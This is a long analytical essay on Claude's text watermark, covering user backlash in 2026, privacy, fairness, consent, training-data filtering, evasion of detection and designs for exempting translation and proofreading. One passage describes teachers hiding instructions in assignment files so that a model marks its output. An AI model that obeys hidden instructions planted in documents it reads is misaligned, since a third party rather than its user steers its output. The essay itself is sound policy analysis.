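False attribution can also harm the company whose watermark is in the text. Suppose someone writes a leaflet that insults an ethnic minority, has Claude translate it into English and distributes it. A newspaper with access to the detector tests the leaflet, gets a positive result and reports that Claude wrote it. The report is false, but Anthropic could not use the watermark to disprove it, because the watermark contains no record of the request.

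Refusing to translate offensive material would keep the model from being blamed for it, but historians, journalists and content moderators often have good reasons to ask for such translations. Someone could then circulate a historian's translation without the commentary. Factual errors raise the same problem. If a user's medical leaflet gives the wrong dose, a faithful translation repeats it, and a reader who detects the watermark may blame the model.

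No such incident appears to be on record, so the risk is hard to weigh. It arises mostly in translation and heavy editing. The provider's interest also differs from the public's, because Anthropic's model did help the leaflet reach English readers, and some of them might reasonably want to know that. An exemption would protect the company from a false claim of authorship, but it would also hide its model's involvement.

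Monash Lens reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced the watermark, and that some feared others would assume the AI had done all the work. The article compares a scientist who has Claude put hard-won ideas into fluent English with someone who has it write generic productivity tips. Both texts carry the same watermark, but only the scientist has much to lose if a reader misinterprets it.

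## Users' control over their text and the interests of readers

Many of the people who objected to Claude's watermark in August 2026 feared someone would misread it. Others thought Anthropic should not put a signal in their writing even if nobody misread it. Readers, however, may want to know which words a machine chose, and AI companies want to keep machine-written text out of their training data. These interests conflict most over translation, because the writer supplied the meaning but the model can leave a clear watermark.

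### The reaction in August 2026

Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions. Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* quotes two of them. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, uses AI for translations and code reviews, and worried that a watermark in code he delivers could trigger contract penalties. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, US, complained that even when people edit their own work, "they add the watermark anyway". A Chinese account of the same interviews, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), adds Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and feared that the mark would remain after Claude had only translated a text, checked its spelling or corrected its citations.

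These fears are most justified for translation, since corrected spelling, citations and short pieces of code carry little or no detectable watermark. Echols's documents may or may not carry a detectable one, depending on how much Claude rewrites.

It is also unclear how many people left. Dozens announced on X that they had cancelled, but Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some of those posts also cited unrelated news about the company. It adds that some users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect AI-generated work. A task exemption is not intended to help those users and would not do so.

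Other critics disputed the idea behind the watermark. Anthropic had written that it usually matters little to a reader whether the weather is "grey" or "overcast". 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that writers choose between such words for a reason, and that Anthropic expects exactness in code but not in prose. It cites two sample answers from Google's SynthID-Text study, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". That difference could matter in a translated medical report, because a patient in respiratory failure may still be breathing.

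But a model without a watermark would also choose between the two phrases at random, and the non-distorting version of SynthID-Text doesn't make the worse choice more common. The article's author largely accepts this, writing that the problem is "not necessarily with text watermarking but with AI-generated text altogether". That problem is a reason to have a person check important translations, watermarked or not.

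### The text belongs to the user

One argument for an exemption is that the content of a translated or proofread text belongs to the person who wrote the original, and that the owner should decide what signals the text carries. The provider should therefore leave out the watermark unless the owner wants it. On Daring Fireball, Gruber goes further and calls it offensive for anything except his own needs to shape the text a model writes for him.

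Owning a text probably does not give someone control over every signal in it. A photo lab could stamp its name on the back of a customer's prints without claiming the pictures. Anthropic likewise says that the watermark does not change who owns an output. In a translation, the user owns the meaning but did not choose the words that form the watermark's pattern. The user has a stronger claim over a proofread text, where nearly all the words are their own, but the watermark is barely detectable there, so an exemption would change little.

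### Help that a writer may keep private

Users have a privacy argument against watermarks whether or not they own the text. People are free to keep quiet about help with their writing unless a rule or a promise requires them to disclose it, and few readers would expect a writer to name a friend who checked her punctuation. No such rule covers most proofreading and translation, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says that laws generally do not require people to disclose every use of AI. A watermark would still reveal the help to anyone with a detector.

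The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, observes that the decision whether to disclose AI use is "rapidly shifting away from the author". Where a journal requires disclosure, a watermark only helps to enforce a duty the author has accepted. In a private letter or an ordinary work email, it reveals AI use that nobody asked the writer to disclose.

The writer Josh Bernoff argues that anyone who objects to the watermark wants to share AI-generated content without identifying it, and that "A real writer never needs to hide their writing process". This is a fair answer to someone who passes off a generated article as their own. But failing to disclose AI use deceives readers only if they could reasonably expect to be told. The English teacher could expect to be told that Claude translated the Polish essay, but a history teacher who allows translation may not expect this.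 People can also have honest reasons for not disclosing AI use. An employee may not want to tell their employer that they have dyslexia, for example, but might have to if their report tests positive and they need to explain the result.

Anthropic replies that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat. That protects someone who posts anonymously. It protects the Polish student less, because her name is at the top of her essay and a teacher who gets a positive test learns that she used Claude.

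The software engineer Sean Goedecke replies that suspicious readers could already paste a text into a style detector such as Pangram, so the watermark exposes few people who were safe before. This is plausible for heavily edited text, which Pangram often flags. But a writer can dispute a judgement about style more easily than a match with the provider's secret key, so the watermark still makes it harder to keep the AI's help private.

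### People who need the help

A third argument concerns fairness. A confident native speaker can write an English report without a model, while a second-language writer or someone with dyslexia may depend on one. Even a perfectly accurate detector would therefore flag people who need this help more often. A rule that places more of its burden on people who are already disadvantaged needs a better justification than one that burdens everyone equally. Padolsey similarly warns that Anthropic's policy "risks concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users".

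The argument applies to some kinds of help more than others. Someone who dictates because she cannot type gets a transcript with almost no watermark. A person with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, might give the model a few keywords for each sentence of a letter and let it write the rest. That letter could carry a strong watermark, even though the writer used the model to make up for a lost ability. The European Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own input, but it is unclear whether turning keywords into sentences would qualify.

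A defender of universal marking could answer that schools and employers should change how they treat such writers, since readers have the same interest in the wording whoever needed help. That would be better if institutions could be relied on to do it. Exempting particular people would be worse than exempting tasks, because people would have to prove a disability or a lack of English to the provider. With a task exemption, the provider would only need to know what the model did to the text.

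### A mark that users cannot see or refuse

The last argument is about consent. People can consent to a condition only if they know about it and can realistically refuse it. Claude users cannot see the watermark, have no general access to the detector and cannot switch the mark off, so their use of Claude is weak evidence that they agree to it. Siegler, a technology writer, objects most to marking text that users never meant to take out of the chat. In a private conversation, there is no reader for the watermark to inform, but the company can't know which answers will stay private, because a user may paste one into an email a month later.

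In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the technology-law scholar Lilian Edwards advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even partially. For proofreading, several Slashdot commenters recommend the less drastic option of asking the model for a list of corrections and entering them in the original by hand. The writer then decides on every change, and the text stays almost entirely in their own words.

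A list of corrections can't help a student who needs a whole essay translated into English. The student could use another company's model, but many large providers have signed the same Code of Practice, so there may be fewer alternatives in future. The consent argument is therefore much stronger for translation than for proofreading.

### What readers may want to know about a translation

The first argument for marking everything is that it helps readers. When a model translates a text, a reader without the original cannot tell the model's errors and tone from the writer's. A reader who knows that a machine did the translation can ask for the original or check an important term.

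Suppose a Polish tenant writes *żądam zwrotu kaucji* ("I demand the return of the deposit") to her landlord, and a model translates it as "I would like to ask about the deposit". The landlord may think she isn't serious. The ownership argument depends on the content being hers, and it was, but the model added the politeness.

The people who most need help with English also have much to gain from watermarks as readers. A patient who speaks only Polish may have to rely on a hospital's machine-translated instructions, and has more reason than most to ask whether anyone checked them. Exempting translation from watermarking would protect that patient when they use AI to translate a letter, but would make it harder for someone acting on their behalf to find out whether the hospital's instructions were machine-translated.

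Edwards argues that the EU's marking duty is meant to alert people that a text may be artificially generated or manipulated, "not to say who wrote it". She compares a watermark to a vehicle's registration, which identifies the registered keeper but not necessarily the driver at the time of an accident. Police still find it useful as a starting point. She thinks the duty would be almost useless if the law allowed watermarks only in wholly generated text.

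The weakness in this argument is that an ordinary reader learns very little from the watermark. The landlord probably has no access to a detector and no reason to test a letter about a deposit. Even a positive result would not show that the letter was a translation. He would learn more from the line "Translated from Polish by Claude", which he could read without access to a detector. However, a visible note depends on the sender's honesty, and someone can delete it when forwarding the letter, so a watermark is a useful backup in a dispute.

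The watermark is also a poor guide to mistakes. If a model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" in a recorded medical consultation, the transcript contains a dangerous error but almost no watermark, while a long translation can carry a strong watermark and have no errors. Readers' interest in knowing about possible errors therefore supports a visible note on transcripts as much as on translations, but it supports a watermark only on translations.

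### One rule for every task

A uniform rule is also easier to explain. A provider can say "Text from supported Claude models carries a watermark", while a task exemption requires users to know whether shortening a translated essay turns it into a summary. A provider that marks everything does not have to guess what a user will do with the text.

But a simple rule can produce results that are hard to interpret. Anthropic says that it marks both translated and proofread text, but under its rule a translated essay will often test positive and a proofread one usually won't. In the example of 1,000 essays, a task exemption complicated the provider's rule but made the teacher's result much easier to interpret.

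Exemptions would make the absence of a mark less informative, but it was never very informative. Anthropic already warns that Claude's text may have no detectable mark if the passage is short, if someone has reworded it or if it came from an older model. With or without exemptions, a teacher should not treat an unmarked essay as proof of human writing.

### Keeping machine text out of training data

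AI companies have their own reason to mark translations. They train models on text from the web, which contains more and more of their models' output. Suppose a translation system mistranslates *rozbiory* as "divisions" on thousands of Polish history websites. If its developers later train it on those pages as examples of good English, it will learn its own mistake again.

Venugopal and colleagues at Google originally built their 2011 watermark to keep machine-translated text out of training data. A translation exemption would remove the mark from the text their method was meant to catch. Proofreading is different because a corrected essay is still mostly human writing, which a developer would normally want to keep. The near absence of a mark in such an essay therefore suits the developer as well as the user.

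A watermark can also show that someone has trained another model on marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used the open model Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with the green-list watermark. They mixed these with unmarked pairs in different proportions and trained a second model on each mixture.

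Running the detector on the second model's writing worked poorly, because the model had learned the key's bias only for runs of tokens that appeared in the marked data, and new text contains few of those runs. The researchers therefore fed marked text into the second model and checked which token it predicted at each position. A model trained on marked text predicted green tokens slightly more often than chance. The researchers scored up to millions of tokens, so that even a small surplus was detectable, and counted each repeated run only once. When 5% of the training data was marked, the second model scored so high that a model not trained on marked text would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching it.

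This version of the test needs access to the suspect model's predictions. Sander and colleagues also designed a weaker test for closed models, which works from the text they produce. In both cases, the watermark is better for users' privacy because the company doesn't have to record everything its model writes. It would have to if it relied on tests that look for particular texts in a model's training data, since those tests require a copy of the texts.

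A translation exemption would not greatly weaken this kind of detection for a general chatbot, because someone copying Claude would mainly collect its answers to questions. The exemption would matter much more if a competitor trained a translation system on Claude's translations.

Anthropic's interest in filtering its training data probably does not, on its own, justify marking the Polish student's essay. Anthropic cannot use its key to detect text from Gemini or ChatGPT, so its filter would miss a large share of the machine translations on the web unless companies shared their detectors. The company also gets most of the benefit, while the student bears the risk of false attribution. Anthropic could instead mark translations with a second key that it used only to filter training data and left out of the detector it offers to schools. This would satisfy the company's interest and remove most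 of the risk to the student, though she would have to trust the company to keep the two uses separate.

### OpenAI's earlier hesitation

OpenAI faced the conflict between users and readers before any law required it to mark text. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a working watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a copy on thevergetoday.pages.dev of a Verge article about that report, says that internal documents called the method "99.9% effective" and that the company had found no loss of quality. In a survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But some ChatGPT users told the company that they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, and OpenAI's staff disagreed about what to do.

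OpenAI then added its reasons to an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). They included the concerns about false positives and non-native speakers that Nemecek and colleagues list. The watermark also worked well against local changes such as paraphrasing but poorly against translation or rewording by another model. The company had prioritized images and audio, which it considered riskier, and was exploring signed metadata for text because a valid signature cannot arise by chance. It may also have had a commercial motive, since some customers had said they would use ChatGPT less.

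A survey respondent could support "an AI detection tool" and still think it should ignore a translated letter, and nothing in the reported result suggests that respondents were asked about one. The result does suggest that people want different things in different roles. For example, someone may welcome a detector when reading a stranger's article but object to one when sending a report to a client.

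### Notice, consent and a switch

Telling users about the watermark answers part of the objection. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their marks on public help pages, and OpenAI tells users in the EU that it marks text to comply with the AI Act. But someone translating a letter in a hurry is unlikely to read a help page. A short notice beside the finished translation would reach more people, and it could link to a tool that tests the user's own text. Even then, the user would have no way to refuse the mark.

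Asking for consent when someone opens an account would give users little control if refusing meant losing the service. It would also miss people who have no account but whose text is watermarked. If a student's cousin uses a Claude account to translate the student's essay, the cousin has agreed to the watermark, but the student who hands in the essay has not.

Letting users switch the watermark off would fully meet the autonomy objection, but it would make detection less useful to readers. Suppose the university tests the same 1,000 essays after the provider has given every user a switch. Of the 200 students who generated their essays, 160 turn the mark off. Of the 200 who had the model translate or heavily edit their own work, only 60 do, because most of them see nothing to hide. With the same detection rates as before, the detector would flag about 40 generated essays, 85 transformed ones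 and six written without a model. Only about 30% of the flagged essays would be generated, half the share under universal marking, and most of the others would come from students who had the model transform their own work and left the mark on. The numbers are hypothetical, but the effect is likely whenever people with something to hide use the switch more than others do.

EU law rules out such a general switch for text that providers must mark. Providers could offer a switch for translation, proofreading and transcription, but the software would first have to recognise those tasks.

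Existing settings don't give writers this choice. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) describes an opt-in for OpenAI's API, but it is controlled by the business that builds an app, not the person typing into it. Google announced in August 2026 that users could remove the visible watermark from some AI-generated images, videos and music, but a text watermark has no visible part to remove.

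Letting users turn off the watermark only for translations would harm readers less than letting them turn it off for everything. The landlord would lose a backup that he probably could not have used, and the provider could make up for some of that loss by adding a visible line to the translation by default. The tenant could delete the line, just as she could leave out a human translator's name. For light proofreading and faithful transcription, a switch would have little effect, because the text carries hardly any watermark.

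## Whether an exemption would invite evasion

If a provider didn't watermark translations and proofread text, people would have a reason to pass off generated text as one or the other. A student who wanted Claude to write her whole essay would benefit if the software treated the job as a translation, because the essay would then reach her teacher without a watermark.

When the provider marks everything, people still have a reason to tell this lie, but they tell it to the teacher instead of the software. In the example of 1,000 essays, universal marking flags 120 students who had the model transform their own work, and who can all truthfully say so. Suppose 60 of the 200 students who generated their essays would give the same explanation. The detector flags 57 of them, so the teacher hears the explanation 177 times, and it is false about a third of the time. A teacher who believes all of these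 students lets the 57 go, much as an exemption would, while one who believes none of them punishes 120 honest students. Universal marking does better than an exemption only if the teacher can tell the two groups apart, for example by asking for the Polish draft.

The harm from an exemption therefore depends on how many more generated essays would get past a school that would otherwise have caught them. That number depends on what other ways students have to avoid detection.

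### What evaders can do already

Someone who wants unmarked text can get it from several sources. As Rijo reports, OpenAI does not mark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU, and people can also run open models on their own computers. The number of sources in Europe should be shrinking now that the EU's deadline for older models has passed.

Rewriting the text also weakens a watermark. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. A partial rewrite may not remove it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that after strong paraphrasing by humans, a watermark could still be detected from 800 tokens on average, or about 600 words, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to leave short runs of the original wording in place. OpenAI's detector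 did much worse on edited text, so resistance to rewriting probably varies a good deal between systems.

Nemecek and colleagues observe that critics of Claude's watermark called it both easy to remove and impossible to escape, and that published research contradicts both claims. An exemption would add no evasion if marks took no effort to remove, whereas all abuse of it would be new evasion if nobody could remove a mark and every model carried one. The amount of evasion an exemption would add is somewhere between these extremes and differs from person to person.

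Casual users work with the model they already have and hand in its output more or less unchanged. In *Position*, a position paper on the incentives around watermarking, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) expect a student to reorder sentences or swap a few words, but not to mount a technical attack. A watermark works on such a student because avoiding it is a nuisance, so an exemption that was easy to abuse would weaken it. If the software relied on the user's description of the task, the student could avoid the watermark with one false sentence. If it compared the input with the output, the student would have to supply a complete text for the model to transform, and a student who wants the model to write the essay doesn't have one.

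An exemption would make little difference to determined users, such as the operators of a network of fake news sites, because they have the resources to run an unmarked model themselves. Most of the added evasion would probably come from less determined people, who would plan a lie but wouldn't go to the trouble of changing provider.

Many people may want to evade watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Stars are bookmarks, so the count suggests interest in an easy way to avoid watermarks but is weak evidence of how many people would use one.

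### Sixty essays that pass as transformations

Suppose the provider exempts transformed text and 60 of the 200 generated essays pass as transformations. The detector flags those 60 at the same 1% rate as other unmarked text and still flags 95% of the remaining 140, so it catches about 134 of the 200, or 67%. The table compares this with other levels of evasion.

| Rule | Generated essays that pass as transformations | Generated essays caught | Total flags | Share of flags that point to generated essays |
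|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | None | 190 (95%) | 316 | 60% |
| Exemption | None | 190 (95%) | 198 | 96% |
| Exemption | 60 | 134 (67%) | 142 | 94% |
| Exemption | 120 | 77 (39%) | 85 | 91% |
| Exemption | 180 | 21 (10%) | 29 | 72% |

Evasion makes the detector miss more essays, but a flag remains good evidence even when many essays evade detection. Each essay that does so removes a correct flag without adding a misleading one, so every row with an exemption has the same eight misleading flags. The share of flags that are correct would fall to 60%, its level under universal marking, only if about 189 of the 200 essays passed as transformations, at which point the detector would catch about 12.

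The 60 is invented, and there appear to be no measurements from a real exemption. It is well below the 160 students who turned the mark off in the earlier user-setting example, because disguising an essay takes more planning than clicking a setting.

The table probably overstates how many detections the school would lose because of the exemption, since it assumes that all 60 students would otherwise have handed in marked text. If 20 of them would have used an unmarked model instead, universal marking would have caught only 171 generated essays. The exemption would then reduce detections by about 38, not 56.

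On the other hand, an easy exemption could tempt students to generate essays they would otherwise have written themselves. If 40 of the 600 did so and all of them evaded detection, there would be 240 generated essays and the detector would catch 56% of them. This possibility is more worrying for a school, because a watermark is supposed to discourage cheating as well as detect it.

### What a school and a disinformation researcher would lose

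If 60 students exploit the exemption, a school that allows translation and editing misses 56 more generated essays than it would if all model output were watermarked. But it also flags 118 fewer honest students who used the model to translate or edit their own work, about two for every additional essay missed. At 20 minutes per flag, checking takes 47 hours instead of 105. Students who paste in the model's answer still face a 95% chance of detection. Most schools that allow translation and editing should probably accept this tradeoff, since a false accusation seriously harms a student and teachers have other ways to find out who wrote an essay. A school that bans all use of AI should not, because the 118 students also broke its rules.

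A disinformation researcher may have different needs from the school. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) separates forensic identification, which is used to determine whether a particular text came from a model, from monitoring a whole ecosystem of content. The school is doing forensic work, so a misleading flag implicates a named student. A researcher measuring how much machine-written text is circulating accuses nobody, so a few misleading flags do little damage, but missed texts distort the total. From the 142 flags, a researcher who corrected for the detector's known error rates would estimate that the model had generated about 141 essays, when it had generated 200. If evasion then became more common, the same calculation would show AI text declining even if the amount stayed the same.

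Translation creates a bigger gap for this researcher, even if nobody lies about how they used the model. A propagandist can write one false story and have a model translate it into a dozen languages. Because the model only translated the story, an exemption would leave all twelve versions unmarked. Universal marking would help only partly, since it would also flag honest translations of the news, and an organised campaign could use a model that doesn't add watermarks. It would still expose some operators, mostly careless ones.

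A second key for translations could help a company filter its training data, and it could also serve this researcher if the provider reported only totals for large collections of text. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that using watermarks for monitoring could reduce some of the tension that forensic use creates between the people who produce content and those who host or read it.

### Honest users who leave

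Universal marking also gives users a reason to change providers. Liu and colleagues argue that users who don't want their text labelled can switch to a company that doesn't mark it or run an open model locally, so "the market discourages, rather than rewards," adopting watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point about early adopters, and says that the wish to keep users outweighs long-term governance aims in a fast-moving market.

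Both papers came out before the EU's duty to mark applied. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the case for such a duty, whose supporters compare watermarks to seat belts and food allergy labels. The harm from misuse is spread so widely that no company has a strong financial reason to act alone, and a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of going first. This resolves the worry about competition for generated text, at least in the EU, but not for translation and proofreading, because the law lets competitors leave those unmarked. A company that marks everything is therefore most likely to lose customers over these two tasks, which regulators considered least in need of a mark.

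There is little evidence that people actually switch. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) finds individual cancellations but no sign of material losses among Claude's subscribers. The clearest case is Arturo Villarroya, the public policy worker who objected to marks on translated and spell-checked text. According to 凤凰网, he cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month and said he was moving to the rival products Cursor and Grok. Anthropic's statement that cancellations had not risen covers only the first few days, and a business that relies on Claude for translation would need longer to move.

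Revenue figures don't settle the matter either. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026) reports an outside estimate that growth in Claude Code's annual recurring revenue had slowed to 5.2%, after a nearly sixfold rise earlier in the year. The estimate runs only to Monday 10 August, when users began posting about cancellations. The article also mentions changes to usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code is a programming tool, so its revenue is weak evidence about translators.

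If people do leave for an unmarked model, the effect depends on who leaves. Suppose the provider marks everything and 60 of the students who want a generated essay go to an unmarked model. The detector catches 134 generated essays, the same number as when 60 students abused the exemption, so the school has the misses that critics of an exemption fear. It also gets none of the exemption's benefit, because the detector still flags 120 students who transformed their own work, and only 51% of its flags are for generated essays.

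Liu and colleagues would rather have the institution that needs the evidence place the mark. They call their method in-context watermarking. A teacher, for example, hides an instruction in the assignment file, much as ICML did in its submitted papers. This works well for the Polish essay, because a student who wants her own draft translated doesn't need to give the model the assignment, while a student who wants the whole essay written may well do so. The provider doesn't have to classify any tasks, and honest users have no reason to leave. But a model may ignore hidden instructions, and the method doesn't help a researcher who studies texts from strangers.

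### Which exemptions are safest

Light proofreading is among the safest tasks to exempt. Software can compare the output with the input and confirm that nearly all the words came from the input, so a user can't get a new essay out of the model by calling the request proofreading. The user could submit an essay that a model had written earlier, but would gain almost nothing, because most of the mark survives the corrections if the essay came from the provider's own marked model, and an essay from an unmarked model never had one. Reformatting is just as safe, and so is transcription if the software can check the transcript against the recording.

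Paraphrasing would be the most dangerous task to exempt, because a paraphrase replaces most of the words while keeping the language and the content, and machine-written text is as easy to paraphrase as any other. Exempting the expansion of notes would be nearly as risky, since a one-line prompt can pass for a very short set of notes. EU law requires a mark on paraphrases that go beyond minor polishing, and almost certainly on expanded notes, so a provider that serves the EU can't safely exempt either task.

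Translation is harder to judge because comparing the Polish and English texts can show that the model added nothing of its own, but not who wrote the Polish. A generated essay would pass this test as easily as the student's. Translation largely erases any mark in the source, and an exempt translation gets no new one, so machine-written text could end up unmarked. A provider could first check the source for its own mark, but it would not recognise text from another company's model.

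How much evasion an exemption would add depends on how much effort people will make to get an unmarked text. Someone willing to generate an essay in one language and submit it in another can already use a translation service that lawfully leaves its output unmarked. Exempting translation in a general chatbot would let people do both steps in one place, which matters most to casual users. Limiting the exemption to a dedicated translation tool would keep some of the inconvenience of using two tools, and it would still give the Polish student an unmarked translation of an essay she wrote herself.

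## How a lab could write a task-dependent rule

A provider that wants to treat a translation differently from an original essay needs software that can tell them apart early enough to affect the text. The six designs in the table differ in what information they use and when they decide.

| Design | What the software uses | When it decides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every free choice | The model's probabilities | At each word | A mark that is stronger where the model had more choice |
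| Classify the request | The prompt and any attached text | Before the first word | An answer that is marked or unmarked throughout |
| Compare the answer with the input | The supplied text and the answer | During or after writing | A mark only on new material |
| Exempt a product | The product that sent the request | When the company builds the product | Unmarked text from that product |
| Use two keys | The request, the supplied text or both | Before each part of the answer | A mark that indicates either generation or transformation |
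| Keep records instead | The finished answer | After writing | Unmarked text with a signed record or a log entry |

### Relying on the model's freedom of choice

Marking every free choice needs no task categories. Anthropic takes this approach, which leaves proofread text almost unmarked without any rule for proofreading.

Some researchers go further and turn the watermark off wherever the model has little choice about the next token (low entropy). *CATMark* (2025) groups similar positions in a text, sets an entropy threshold for each group from the tokens so far, and marks only the tokens above it. It is meant for output that mixes tasks, such as code with comments in ordinary language. *Learning to Watermark* (2025) replaces the threshold with a trained selector that uses both meaning and entropy to choose which tokens to mark.

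Raising such an entropy threshold until translations went unmarked would also leave many summaries unmarked, and EU law requires providers to mark those. A summary that reuses most of an article's words can give the model as little choice of wording as a translation does. Entropy measures how many wordings were open to the model, which is a poor guide to who supplied the meaning.

A provider also cannot count on the watermark staying weak. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* treats weak watermarks in translations and summaries as a neglected problem, and *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* strengthens the watermark on words that fit the intended translation. If this research succeeds, text that is nearly unmarked today may become detectable without any change in the provider's policy.

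### Classifying the request or the product

A request classifier is a program that reads the prompt and any attached text, then sets whether the sampler uses the key for the whole answer. It fails when the prompt isn't enough to predict what the model will do. For example, "Translate this and make it work for British readers" could produce a close translation or one with several new examples.

The provider also has to choose between missing more required marks and marking more exempt text. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests are for exempt tasks and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It correctly leaves 285 answers unmarked, but also leaves out the mark on 35 that need one. If the provider sets the classifier to exempt only the clearest cases, it might wrongly exempt only three or four of those 35, but recognise only 210 of the exempt requests and mark the answers to the other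 90.

Exempting a product avoids this guesswork, since someone who opens a translation tool has already chosen the task. But a tool built on a general language model may follow instructions in the text instead of translating them. If a student types "Write an essay on the partitions of Poland" in Polish, the correct output is that one sentence in English. A poorly built tool might write the essay instead, without a watermark. Comparing the output's length with the source's would catch most of these cases, because a translation is rarely several times as long as its source.

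### Comparing the answer with the supplied text

Watermarking only new text is difficult, though it seems the most precise design. For proofreading, software would have to follow the user's draft as the model reproduces it and use the key only where the model departs from it. But the sampler has to pick each word before the software can tell whether it departs from the draft, and by then the key has already influenced the choice.

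Splitting the choice in two solves this. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to keeping the user's word and 0.4 to replacing it with one of several others. The sampler first uses an ordinary random number to decide whether to keep the word. It uses the key only if it has to choose a replacement. Every word keeps its original probability on average, and the key has no effect on which of the user's words are kept. The key wouldn't affect an optional comma either, because adding the comma is the only alternative to leaving it out, so there would be no replacements to choose between.

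This refinement removes a mark that was already barely detectable. It doesn't exempt translations, because the English words don't match the Polish draft and the software would treat the whole text as new. To exempt a translation, the software has to compare the meanings of the two texts.

Fu and colleagues also built their green list from words in the supplied text, but they did so to protect quality. Human judges preferred the results to those of the ordinary green-list watermark about 55% of the time. A detector needs the supplied text to reconstruct the list, so the method would be of little use to a teacher who has only the finished essay. The two-step sampler's detector doesn't need that text, because it can score every word in the usual way.

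### The timing problem

Comparing meanings works best on a finished text, but the sampler adds the watermark while it generates the text. As Raschka explains, the key and the preceding words influence the choice of each word. A chat product shows the words as they are generated, so the user has read most of the answer by the time the software detects that the model has added a paragraph of its own to a translation. At that point, the software can't add or remove the watermark without changing the words.

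The provider could check each answer before showing it to the user. If the check finds a watermarked translation exempt, the model has to write a second version without the watermark. If 30% of answers are exempt, the provider generates 1.3 answers per request on average. Starting with an unmarked version would raise the average to 1.7, because the other 70% would need rewriting. At 50 words a second, the user would wait ten seconds for a 500-word translation, or twenty if it had to be rewritten, instead of seeing words almost immediately. The second version would also need its own check, because the model generates it afresh and could add something that the first version did not contain.

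Anthropic's mark currently uses no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, so holding answers back would give up both advantages. The European Commission allows providers to add a mark after generation, but adding one to the word choices at that stage means rewording the text. A contract would then be translated and reworded, and either step could introduce an error.

Several methods reduce the delay:

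- The software can hold back one paragraph at a time. A 100-word paragraph takes two seconds at the same speed, and only the paragraphs that fail the check need rewriting.
- In a translation, the software can track the model's progress through the source. Once the model has translated the last sentence of a letter, anything that follows is new, and the sampler can switch on the mark there. This misses a sentence that the model slips in halfway.
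- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the software can look there for a plan to add material. The plan is only evidence, because the model may depart from it, and a user could tell the model to describe an essay as a translation.

For text that nobody reads as it arrives, such as a batch of product descriptions translated overnight, holding answers back costs only computing time.

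### Two keys, or one mark with a message

If a lab uses separate watermark keys for generated and transformed text, misclassifying a task does less harm than it would if transformed text were exempt. If 60 students pass off generated essays as translations, the essays still carry the transformation mark, so the teacher learns that a model was involved. Using the wrong key would probably also comply with EU law, which requires output to be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated" without requiring providers to distinguish between the two.

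Testing for two keys makes a detector somewhat less sensitive. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate, the detector will flag about 2% of unmarked texts. To keep the total at 1%, each test needs a z-score of about 2.58 instead of 2.33, which takes about 22% more text. Under the one-round formula, a translation would need roughly 660 words instead of 543.

A provider could instead use one key and hide a short message in the mark. *ClockMark* (Qiu, Fang and Chang, 2026) embeds a message of several bits in every watermarked token while preserving the model's probabilities. After edits to the text, its detector correctly recovered up to 16 percentage points more of the bits than the best of 12 other methods. One bit would be enough to distinguish a transformation from a generation. But if the detector misread that bit, it would report an honest translation as generated text, so the provider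 should report the task only when the evidence for the bit is strong. A longer message could also identify the user. Anthropic promises that its mark contains no such information, and a provider that adopted messages would need to publish every value it uses.

### Unmarked text with records

Signed metadata and logs avoid the timing problem because software creates them after the model has finished. They can also hold information that a watermark can't. For example, a signed receipt could record that the model translated a particular Polish text into a particular English one. The student could show her teacher the receipt and the Polish draft to support her account of what the model did, but the receipt wouldn't show who wrote the draft.

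A receipt protects only someone who keeps it, and metadata is lost when a user copies text out of a file. But metadata is easier for users to check, since Anthropic has a free public tool for checking a file's Content Credentials, while its text detector remains in private preview.

A log stays with the provider, so it survives copying. To recognise text after small edits, the provider could store a fingerprint of every run of eight words. A 500-word essay has 493 such runs, and 25 scattered changes would break at most 200 of them, leaving at least 59% to match. Unlike a watermark, a log doesn't weaken when the model has little choice of words. If the model fixes only the commas in an essay, most runs in the log are the user's own, and a search would match the draft she wrote before she opened the chatbot. The log would also have to record the task to avoid such false attributions, which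 a watermark would almost never create.

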